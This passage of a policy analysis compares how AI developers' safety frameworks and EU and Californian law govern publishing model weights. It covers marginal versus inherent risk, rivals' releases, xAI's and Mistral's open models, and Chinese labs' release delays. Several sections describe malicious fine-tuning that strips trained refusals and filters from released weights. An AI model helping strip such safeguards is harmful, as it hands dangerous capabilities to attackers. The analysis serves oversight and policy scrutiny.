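- **Hacking:** version 2.2 listed it as an ability to keep under assessment, and version 3.4 has no threshold for it.

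The last gap, which could matter most, is that nothing in version 3.4 implies that a model's weights must stay private if its only dangerous ability is hacking. Anthropic could still keep them private, and it has stated since April 2026 that it may pause development or deployment whenever it sees fit. But outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to either step, because it has not promised to take them.

Anthropic can also depart from the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, because it commits only to keep to them "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It adds that it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Publishing a dangerous model would remove every hosted safeguard, so Anthropic would have great difficulty claiming to have made that attempt. Still, this wording is weaker than the requirement in version 2.2, under which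 Anthropic restricted deployment if it could not meet the standards.

The reporting timetable suits hosted models better than published ones. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Publishing the weights of an existing model would not make it more capable, so the public analysis could come months later, in a Risk Report explaining why Anthropic thought the benefits justified the risks. Google DeepMind also weighs benefits against risks in its benefits clause, but Anthropic at least promises to publish its reasoning.

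Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided on deployment and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, before going ahead. Under version 3.4, the same two people decide, but they tell the board and the trust promptly after approving the Risk Report. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. If the board learns of a mistake afterwards, it can still have a hosted model withdrawn.

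### The gap in the industry recommendations

Anthropic's advice to other developers also omits open models. At the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A person who downloads published weights has not stolen them or, at least in the ordinary sense, used a product.

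For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security that would stop even well-resourced groups from causing a catastrophe through "unauthorized access to or modification of models", including modified weights. This wording comes closest to describing malicious fine-tuning, but an open licence usually authorises both the access and the modification.

The omission is strange, given that Anthropic rewrote its policy out of concern about developers with weak protections. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights has given up more protections than one with a mediocre filter. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission. It may have thought the point too obvious to state, or it may have wanted to avoid seeming to call for a ban on open models.

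The recommendations would still reach open developers if governments adopted the arrangement Anthropic prefers, in which outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Any competent body would ask a developer of open weights about downloads, however the recommendations were worded. Until then, each developer judges its own argument, and one that wanted to publish its weights could truthfully say it had addressed both routes Anthropic names.

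### One model with two sets of safeguards

Keeping the weights also lets Anthropic offer the same model on different terms to different people, as it does with Claude Fable 5, which is heavily filtered, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for trusted partners.

The policy has allowed special access for vetted users from the start. In 2023, Anthropic said, as an example, that it might offer a small group of vetted researchers biology capabilities that could help cancer research but also cause harm. Version 2.2 let trusted users have a model with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring, secure access and stored logs, gave equivalent assurance. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes its October 2024 proposal to judge partners by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their planned use. Version 3.4 keeps the arrangement as "exemptions to classifier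 guards" for trusted users.

The earlier algebra shows why the arrangement can work. The invented model has an inherent risk of 10 and a limit of 2. If the partners' version has filters that block only 30% of the risk, and vetting and monitoring remove 80% of what is left, the residual risk is 10 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.4, so the developer may offer it. Offering the same version to everybody without vetting or monitoring would leave a risk of 7. Filters and vetting can substitute for each other as long as the host controls both.

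Filters and partner-only access cannot be enforced on published weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so if Anthropic published Fable 5's weights, anyone could run that model without the filters, and Mythos 5 would no longer be reserved for partners. The same would be true of any developer whose public and restricted products share a model.

Commercial interest and safety both favour this arrangement, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. It lets Anthropic sell a model that it might otherwise have to withhold, and gives defenders a tool without giving it to attackers. But its partners have to accept Anthropic's judgement of who deserves access, and they can lose that access overnight, as they did during the suspension in June 2026.

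### A model over the threshold, and one just under it

The first test case is a model that is safe enough to host but over the biological threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could host it at ASL-3. If Anthropic proposed to publish its weights, the experts would attack it with fine-tuning and find a risk of 15, and the model would fail unless unusually strong protection survived in the weights. Under version 3.4, publishing it would break Anthropic's plan to keep filters on such models. The release should fail under both versions, but version 2.2 gives the reason in the footnote, while readers of version 3.4 have to infer it from a sentence about filters.

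The policy's older versions handle the second test case, in which fine-tuning would raise the model's risk from 1.5 to 2.25, surprisingly well. In 2023 Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if it could reach the dangerous level with further training, or other improvements, costing less than 1% of its original training. gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, so its limit would be 21,000 chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues used about 34 chip-hours to attack their much smaller model. Anthropic chose this definition because somebody might steal the model and fine-tune it, so a precaution against theft also served as a fine-tuning test before release.

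Version 2.0 replaced the 1% figure with a more general requirement, because Anthropic had found that specific methods went out of date. Anthropic now had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold with improvements available to a moderately resourced group, and to leave headroom in case someone stole the model "in the months following testing". The minimum fine-tuning covered following instructions, using tools and refusing less. It did not cover biology, but testers were to consider what a realistic attacker could do. A careful team would find the 2.25, and Anthropic would then have to apply ASL-3 safeguards even to the hosted model, whereas Meta could host the same model with ordinary precautions and only refuse to publish it.

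Anthropic's approach costs more for a model the company never intends to release, but the approach protects against theft. Its safety margin covers only a few months, which is too short for open release because released weights stay public for years.

Version 3.4 has no comparable test. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, but promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. Its teams may well fine-tune models on biology as part of that effort. If they did not, they would measure the risk at 1.5 and place the model below the threshold, and nothing in the policy would stop Anthropic from publishing it.

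## When a comparable model is already available

In the third test case, a developer wants to publish a model that is over the biological threshold, and anyone can already download another company's model that gives just as much help. The developer can argue that its own release would change very little. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all allow for this argument, but on very different terms. Meta compares its models with other companies' models but has no rule that relaxes its requirements when a rival has released something similar.

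### How marginal risk differs from inherent and residual risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk in the world with the release minus the risk without it. Inherent and residual risk depend on the model, its safeguards and how the developer deploys it. Marginal risk also depends on what other companies have done, so it can fall suddenly when a rival publishes an equally capable model.

The model in the third test case has an inherent risk of 10, which rises to 15 after release and malicious fine-tuning. The other company's model is just as dangerous, so attackers can already reach a risk of 15. If they use the better of the two models, the total stays at 15 and the marginal risk is zero. If the new model had a risk of 17, its marginal risk would be 2.

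Two models are rarely such close substitutes. The new one may run on cheaper hardware or reach people who never tried the other, and then it adds some risk even if both get the same test scores. The marginal risk also depends on how people access the rival's model. If the rival only hosts its model, behind weak filters that leave a residual risk of 6, publishing the weights of an equally capable model would raise the risk from 6 to 15, a marginal risk of 9. A developer that compared only the models' capabilities would wrongly put the marginal risk at zero.

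Each company measures at least some dangers against a baseline that does not change when a rival releases a model. Google DeepMind measures how much a model helps attackers compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for novel weapons. Meta tracks only "net new" catastrophes, meaning those that people could not already cause with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. The spread of capable open models therefore does not take biological weapons off its list. Companies mostly consider rivals' models later, when they decide how much protection a dangerous model needs.

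### What a rival's model can change

| Company | What a rival's model can affect | Hosting or release | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Judgement of residual risk; security required for the weights | Both | The rival's model is similarly capable and has weaker protection |
| OpenAI | Safeguards required for the dangerous ability | Both on paper, mainly hosting in practice | Confirmation, public acknowledgement, no meaningful increase in overall risk, and stronger safeguards than the rival's |
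| Meta | Choice of tests; judgement of residual risk | Both | Safeguards must still bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Anthropic | Promises to delay highly capable models; the justification for accepting risk | Deployment in general, with no mention of weights | Disclosure, and board approval if the argument plays a major role |

Google DeepMind makes the broadest allowance for comparable models. In judging residual risk, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It considers its safeguards adequate once they reduce "the increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level, which is close to a definition of marginal risk. It may also lower the recommended security for the weights if public models with similar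 abilities have weaker security, and models with published weights have none.

Google DeepMind sets few limits on this allowance. In its main example, the rival's safeguards are weaker than Google's, but it does not make that a condition. It also does not promise to tell the public or to confirm the rival's abilities to any particular standard. The example compares models that have reached the same capability level, but a level is only a minimum. If the threshold were a risk of 2, models with risks of 2.1 and 10 would both reach it, but releasing the second would add a great deal of risk even if the first were already available.

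The allowance is narrower for models that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind does not list other companies' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards in this case, though it still counts them in the security test. It does not explain why, but one good reason would be that a rival's model does not reduce the danger of a misaligned model working inside Google.

OpenAI attaches more conditions. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that ability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may make the adjustment only if:

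- it judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim

The requirement to stay more protective makes the option much more useful for hosting than for release. If the rival has published its weights and outsiders have removed the refusals, almost any hosted service with working filters is more protective. Published OpenAI weights whose refusals were as easy to remove would only match the rival's, so OpenAI could use the option to publish only if its weights kept more protection after tampering.

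Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI does mention Critical systems in this passage, so the report is fair but incomplete. The passage only allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards, and in April 2025 it had not yet written any for the Critical level.

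OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other developers' deployments whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and none of the conditions above apply to that judgement. If the group gave the baseline a lot of weight, it could accept weaker safeguards without any announcement. OpenAI presumably does not intend this, since it would make the conditions pointless. It could clarify this in the rewrite of the framework that The Next Web reported in August.

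Meta identifies a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', for each frontier model. It uses the class to anticipate risks and choose suitable tests and safeguards, and it reports the comparison models' results. When it assesses residual risk, it also considers test results and incidents from other relevant models. Meta does this for every type of deployment, and the evidence can be a reason not to release a model, for instance if criminals have already misused a similar open model.

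Meta can rate a model Critical because it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The model can hardly do that if a rival's equally capable model is already available, so Meta might rate it High instead. This would make little difference to deployment, since at both levels Meta requires safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

Anthropic's appendix on competitors mainly describes when the company will be stricter. Anthropic sets out three scenarios:

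- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors have strong safety measures.** It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can.
- **One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost.** It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

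Anthropic's promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. They do not cover a model whose only danger is biological weapons. One of the promises applies only while Anthropic is ahead, so it can lapse if a rival has a comparable model.

Outside these scenarios, Anthropic can still argue that its models add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on this argument when it finds that the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its abilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its judgement. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own share is small.

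### The third test case under the four frameworks

All four companies could host the model regardless of what their rivals do, because hosting leaves a residual risk of 1 and the limit is 2. They disagree about publishing the weights.

Google DeepMind could approve the release. The model would fail the deployment test if reviewers looked only at the risk of 15, but they may also consider that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. If they conclude that the release adds almost no risk, the model can pass. It can also pass the security test, either through the comparison with the other public model or through the benefits clause. Reviewers could still refuse, since Google DeepMind says only that the assessment "could" include other models.

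OpenAI should refuse to release the weights unless they retain more protection than the rival's, but it could host the model with weaker safeguards than usual. Filters that blocked 60% of the risk instead of 90% would leave a residual risk of 4, which is twice the normal limit but far below the 15 that attackers can already reach. OpenAI would have to announce the weaker safeguards and judge that they did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

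Meta should also refuse, as in the first test case, because another company's release is not a safeguard. But a substantial contribution has to be a material factor, so a team could argue that a model does not contribute substantially if attackers would succeed without it. Meta rules out this argument in its cyber scenarios by comparing costs with a world without frontier AI, but it does not do so in its biological scenarios.

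As in the first test case, publishing the weights would break Anthropic's plan to keep filters on such models, which it expects to carry out "regardless of what any other company does". Anthropic could depart from the plan and report the change, arguing that the release adds little marginal risk. But if that argument played a major role in the decision, Anthropic would need approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an obstacle that Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't have.

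### Small additions that accumulate

A rule that limits the marginal risk of each release may not limit the total risk. Suppose each release may add up to 2 units to the existing risk, which starts at zero. One developer publishes a model with a risk of 2, and another then publishes a model with a risk of 4, which adds only 2. If this continues, the fifth model has a risk of 10 and nobody has broken the rule, but that same model would have been at five times the limit if it had been proposed first. After *n* releases the total can be 2*n*, whether they come from one company or several.

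Tse and colleagues and OpenAI's own researchers have warned of this pattern. One reply is that it does not arise when the models really are equal, as in the third test case, where the marginal risk is zero and repeated releases add none. This is correct but hard to apply, because developers cannot measure risk precisely. If a measurement can be wrong by 2 units, a developer cannot tell an equal model from one that adds 2, so a series of supposedly equal releases could still raise the risk in the same way.

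Another reply is that society adapts between releases, for example by fixing software flaws and screening DNA orders more carefully. If better defences removed 1 unit of risk between each release and the next, the total after five releases would be 6 instead of 10, which is still three times the limit for a single release. Defences would have to remove 2 units each time to keep the total within that limit, and nobody has shown that they do. The reply is stronger for hacking, where the same models help defenders, than for biology, where a defence may take years to build.

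Developers also argue, as Anthropic did for its 2026 rewrite, that holding back achieves little if less careful companies go ahead anyway. The argument has force for a single company facing rivals it cannot influence. It is much weaker if the rivals reason the same way, because each company then treats a risk as unavoidable when the others are creating it partly in response to that company. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival partly addresses this, since OpenAI cannot be as lax as the least careful developer. But if that developer has published unprotected weights, the requirement sets a very low minimum.

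The most direct solution is to cap total risk. With a cap of 6 units, the first three releases in the example would go ahead and the fourth would not, even though it adds no more risk than each of the others. Latecomers would object, and companies outside the agreement could ignore the cap. Enforcing it would require a body with authority over all companies, which Anthropic recommends in general terms. Anthropic's promise to disclose absolute risk is more modest, but it would at least let readers see the total, which a marginal analysis leaves out.

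Accumulation is worse for published weights because each release permanently raises the baseline. If a rival had published equally capable weights because Fable 5 was already available, that justification would no longer have held when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, but the weights would have remained available.

### How far open models trail the best hosted models

The marginal-risk argument comes up often because open models are not far behind hosted ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmark results into an index of general ability, put the lag at about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between a hosted model first reaching a score and an open model matching it.

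In a more recent example, Meta published Muse Spark Open about two months after the hosted model it came from. That interval is shorter than either estimate, but it reflects a single company's decision.

If the lag stays near four months, a developer that launches a leading hosted model in January can expect a downloadable model of similar general ability around May. It could then claim that releasing its own weights would add little risk. Under a loose rule on marginal risk, a model too dangerous to publish in January might become publishable in May, even though neither the model nor its safeguards had improved. Only one other company would have to publish first, so the least cautious capable developer would effectively decide for the others. But the delay gives defenders some time to prepare, and a developer that waits does less harm than one that publishes first.

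### Why the general lag does not settle a particular case

General rankings are not enough to tell whether two models are equally dangerous, because an average over many subjects can hide large differences in the one that matters. Kimi K3, for example, beat the hosted Muse Spark on half of Meta's chemical and biological tests and trailed it on the other half.

Training data can widen the difference. If one developer filters out dangerous biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and another does not, their models could score the same on a general index while only the unfiltered one could help with a biological weapon. If a developer cited the filtered model to justify releasing an unfiltered one, the marginal risk could be almost the whole risk of the new model. Hacking results could mislead in the same way, since a short lag on cyber tasks is little evidence of a short lag in virology.

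Most general comparisons also use models as their developers published them, whereas attackers can fine-tune open models. The third test case assumes that both models are equally dangerous after fine-tuning, but a developer making a real decision has to test that. The developer also needs to consider who can run each model, since a weaker model that runs on a home computer may give a small group more practical help than a stronger one that needs a rack of chips.

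Even a good comparison in the right domain covers only the models available on the day of the test. Knowing that an open model is four months behind a hosted one also isn't enough to determine which side of a risk threshold each is on. For example, if the threshold is 2, an open model at 1.9 and a hosted one at 2.1 are almost equal but on opposite sides. If hosted models crossed the threshold a year ago, both are probably well over it, and the open model can be dangerous even though its capabilities aren't new.

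## xAI and Mistral: open releases under general risk policies

Open models trail hosted ones by only a few months, so a developer can keep the marginal risk of its releases low by publishing only older models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has come close to doing this, though without a written policy. Mistral, France's leading developer, publishes its largest models while they are new and appears to have no public safety framework. European law applies to both companies, and California's law applies to xAI.

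### What xAI requires before a release

xAI's (2026) current *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, in effect since 30 June, has no separate rule for publishing weights. xAI promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin, and to choose safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The framework therefore treats publishing weights as ordinary deployment with fewer safeguards, and a careful team would count only the safeguards that remain in the weights after release.

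Of the safeguards xAI lists, only trained refusals would remain in the weights after release. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to use filters and system prompts (standing instructions that the host places before the user's text). xAI may still monitor software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, and it takes reports from people who modify its models. It could learn of harm done with a downloaded model this way, but closing accounts would not stop that harm.

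The framework that xAI (2025) published in December was looser than the current version in that it included the "type of release" clause, cited earlier as an example of discretion, but firmer in that it set numerical limits. A system could be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on the MASK honesty test. xAI has since dropped both the clause and the limits, and now refers to "risk tiers" that it does not publish.

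xAI set its limit of 1 in 20 for "system deployment", and a system normally includes its filters. A team could therefore have tested the hosted product, met the limit, and published the weights without the filters. The limit could have stopped an open release if xAI had applied it to the model alone, because xAI's defence in biology and chemistry depended heavily on filters that screened conversations for narrow topics.

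The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, gave xAI an F. It called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure connected a breach to a deployment decision. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the experts were judging the December text. The new version partly addresses the criticism by requiring an acceptable level of risk before public release, but without published tiers, outsiders cannot check whether xAI has met that requirement.

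Under the current framework, xAI should refuse to publish the model in the first test case, which is safe enough only when hosted. It would probably publish the model in the second test case, which fine-tuning pushes over the threshold. xAI would at least assess that release, because it judges every risk it identifies, even when a model is below a threshold. But it does not commit to fine-tuning a model as an attacker would, and it would miss the problem if it tested only the original model.

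### Grok's weights and the schedule for publishing them

| Model | Training began, according to xAI | Launch | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | About August 2023 | November 2023 | March 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2.5 | About February 2024 (Grok 2) | August 2024 (Grok 2) | August 2025 | Custom, with limits on commercial derivatives |
| Grok 3 | About September 2024 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 | Not announced |

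xAI published the weights of Grok-1 when the model was about four months old, and those of Grok 2.5 when it was up to a year old. It does not appear to have published tests of dangerous capabilities with either release. Its first framework, a draft issued in February 2025, applied only to models not yet in development, so it excluded all three models in the table (xAI, 2025). The version of 20 August 2025, in force when Grok 2.5 came out, dealt with the "release of AI models such as Grok", and its opening statement of purpose contained no such exclusion.

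When Musk released Grok 2.5, he wrote that xAI would open Grok 3 "in about 6 months", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. In early February 2026 he was asked on X whether this would still happen and answered "Yes". His answer only repeated the promise, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described it as fulfilling the pledge. The six months ran out later that month, and there is no clear record that xAI has published the weights since. xAI had already missed one deadline. It promised in its draft framework to publish an update within three months, but took six.

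According to TechBriefly, xAI tends to open a previous generation of its models once the newer one is stable. This fits Grok 2.5 and the plan for Grok 3, but it fits Grok-1 less well because that model was still new when xAI released it. Two releases and one planned release are weak evidence for a rule, and nothing in xAI's framework would stop it from publishing a new model or keeping an old one private.

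Delaying the release of Grok 3's weights lowers the marginal risk only if open models have caught up by the release date. Musk announced a date of February 2026 before anyone could know how a year-old Grok 3 would compare with the open models available then. For the delay to serve safety, its length would have to depend on that comparison.

Delaying open release also offers less protection as models become more capable. In December 2025 xAI rated its models below a human professional at offensive hacking and relied on basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give "meaningful uplift" in planning attacks and developing exploits. Such a model would still have those abilities if xAI published its weights a year after launch.

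The same difficulty arises sooner in biology. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI credits Grok 4 with strong abilities in biology and chemistry, so preventing misuse depends on its safeguards. AI Lab Watch considers misuse through an API a fairly small problem, partly because a hosted model only has to be no more helpful than the open models people can already download. That argument gets weaker if xAI releases Grok 4's weights. Even Grok 3 may be closer to Grok 4 than readers would expect from the version numbers, because xAI gives about September 2024 as the start of training for both. If they share an original training run, releasing Grok 3's weights would give outsiders much of what xAI started from when it built Grok 4.

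### Mistral's open models

Mistral was not on METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies and recommended that it publish a full safety framework. Outsiders can therefore judge Mistral's approach only from its releases.

| Model | Date | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | Not published |
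| Large 3, and three smaller Ministral 3 models | 2 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Medium 3.5 | 29 April 2026 | Modified MIT licence |
| Large 4 | Preview 6 October 2026, weights 29 October | Modified MIT licence; selling it as a service needs a separate licence |

Mistral has no equivalent of xAI's delay. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* described Large 3 as the company's most capable model to date when Mistral published it. Mistral had held back the smaller Medium 3, offering it through its API and to businesses. Danger cannot explain that choice, since Mistral opened the larger and stronger Large 3 seven months later. A commercial motive fits better, and the change in licences supports that explanation. Mistral moved from Apache 2.0, which lets anyone sell the model as a service, to terms for Large 4 that reserve this business for Mistral.

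Mistral published little about the safety of Large 3. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how open model releases are, found no paper on the model. It found a model card that mainly explains how to run the model, but the index's link to the card leads to another company's model.

Large 4 is a much more serious test because it has about a trillion parameters and Mistral promotes it for defence against cyberattacks. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* confirms that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days later than some reports said but within the month Mistral had promised. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it has adapted the safeguards to address this. By Mistral's own measurement, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate among open models.

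The model therefore answers about one malicious request in thirty even before anyone fine-tunes it. Mistral also wants the model to help defenders. Gerke reports in *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor* that it should refuse security work much less often than closed models do. A host can tell a defender from an attacker partly by the account's history. A downloaded model has only the wording of the request, and an attacker can describe the same task as defensive.

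In a contest run by Mistral, Large 4 solved 18 of 19 hacking puzzles within 40 minutes, and the second-placed GLM 5.2, an open model from China, solved 16. If the result is right, the release slightly advanced what open models can do. The margin is small and no outsider has checked it, but Mistral advertises Large 4 as the best open model at hacking, so it can hardly argue that publishing the model adds nothing. Mistral does not appear to have published a test of the model after malicious fine-tuning.

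The 23 days between the preview and the weights gave Mistral some chance to find and fix problems before release. People can look for jailbreaks in a preview, but they cannot retrain the model. Mistral had also committed to the October date on the day the preview began, which left little room to delay if problems emerged. Selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, get a specialised variant. A skilled team could try to build something similar from the general model, since Mistral has published its weights.

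### When European law treats an open model as a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models by the computing used to train them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the threshold is 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and 10^25 for those with "systemic risk", which include Grok 3. Below 10^25, providers mainly have to supply documentation and comply with copyright law, and the Act waives much of the documentation for models under a free and open licence. Above 10^25, the waiver no longer applies, and providers must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights.

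Mistral's legal pages list Large 3 and Medium 3.5 as "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. news.at could not find the classification for Large 4 in Mistral's documents. Mistral has disclosed that it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, but apparently not for how long. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the rate used earlier for gpt-oss, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 30 days. Blackwell chips are faster than that, so a month or so of training would have been enough. Large 3, trained on 3,000 older chips, would have needed about 39 days at the same rate.

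Mistral's legal obligations depend heavily on this undisclosed number. If Large 4 is below the threshold, European law has almost no rules on whether it was safe to publish. Mistral might not qualify for the documentation waiver, since the model's licence restricts who may sell it as a service. If Large 4 is above the threshold, Mistral owed a full assessment before the preview, and it may have sent one to the European Commission without telling the public.

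### The Code of Practice and released weights

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which they must obey whether or not they sign the Code. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Mistral is a signatory, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026.

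Signatories to the Code may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and xAI's strongest promise repeats this commitment almost word for word. The Code also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks, such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the company will release and distribute the model. xAI copied the phrase about release and distribution into its framework but left out fine-tuning attacks. It is still committed to guarding against them because it signed the chapter. The Code's example safeguards include withholding the weights at first, which is roughly what Mistral did with Large 4 for 23 days.

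This is the only rule that can stop either company from releasing a model on safety grounds, and each company applies the rule to itself. Each signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable, although the Code requires measurable risk tiers defined by capabilities. An honest team would block the release in the first test case, because it would have to show that the safeguards survive fine-tuning. It should also catch the problem in the second, if it drew out the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could.

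The Code's duty to protect weights from theft, by contrast, does not restrict publication, because it ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. OpenAI and Anthropic leave open whether a company can publish weights it has promised to protect, but the Code lets its signatories do so. Any objection to publication under the Code therefore has to be based on its rules on acceptable risk.

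A model is also exempt from the security duty if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies adopting the Code, includes the same exemption. A thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is publicly available. This reasoning relies on marginal risk and has its usual weakness, since a model that is weaker overall may be stronger in biology. Each stronger open release, including Large 4, also exempts more hosted models. The exemption covers only theft, so a company that wants to publish an exempt model must still find its risks acceptable.

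xAI has more time than Mistral for its older models. Providers whose models were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Grok 3 launched in February 2025. Whether publishing its weights later would count as putting a new model on the market is unclear.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), its main duties require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report serious incidents. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

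The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the same rate per chip, the roughly 200,000 chips xAI used for Grok 3 would pass that threshold in about six days, while Mistral's 3,800 would take about ten months. The law therefore probably does not cover Large 4.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds and judges safeguards before deployment, but it does not forbid the release of any model. The developer must also describe how it secures "unreleased" weights, a word OpenAI probably took from the law for its own governance document. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so the definition covers open weights. But a developer must publish a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. xAI could probably release the unchanged weights of a model it already hosts without a new report, even though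 the safeguards described in the old one would no longer apply.

| Rule | Effect on publishing weights | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, documentation | Disclosure only | Applies | Applies, unless the waiver covers the model |
| AI Act and Code, systemic risk | Can stop a release, if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Applies, with a later deadline for older models | Applies only above 10^25 operations |
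| Code, protection from theft | None, since the duty ends at publication | Applies to unpublished weights, with the exemption above | Same, if the model has systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Disclosure, and a duty to follow the company's own framework | Applies | Probably does not apply |

The duty in the last row is legally enforceable. According to METR's excerpt from the law, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* notes that violations carry civil penalties. If xAI wrote that it would not publish a model that reached a given threshold after fine-tuning, California could penalise it for publishing one. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid precise promises. xAI removed its numerical limits six months after the law took effect. Legal risk may have been the reason, or xAI may simply have dropped the numbers when it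 rewrote the document around the European Code.

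## Open releases by Chinese developers

Z.AI, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, developed GLM 5.2, the model that came second to Mistral's Large 4 in the hacking contest. Z.AI and its Chinese rivals DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba release capable open models every few months. China now has the world's largest collection of these models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. METR's December 2025 list of companies with a safety framework included no Chinese developer. In the second half of 2026, Chinese companies began to delay releasing weights, weaken models before release or keep them closed, and in December one of these companies published a framework.

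### What the developers have written down

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported on 4 December that DeepSeek's new risk-management framework sets conditions for future releases, including restrictions on opening weights. If the framework allows DeepSeek to host a model whose weights it may not release, then DeepSeek has stated a separate criterion for open release, which OpenAI and Anthropic leave readers to infer. How much the framework limits releases will depend on how precisely DeepSeek defines the conditions and whether it tests fine-tuned copies against them. The framework covers only future models, so it does not apply to DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are already public.

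Z.AI has cited a dangerous capability as its reason for delaying a release, but it has not said what level of that capability would make it refuse to release a model. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Concordia AI later wrote its guide to open-weight release with Z.AI, so Wagner is not a fully independent source.

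Z.AI may also have promised a policy, since the security blog subdepthtech describes it as the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. The guide Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI recommends steps to developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to following them.

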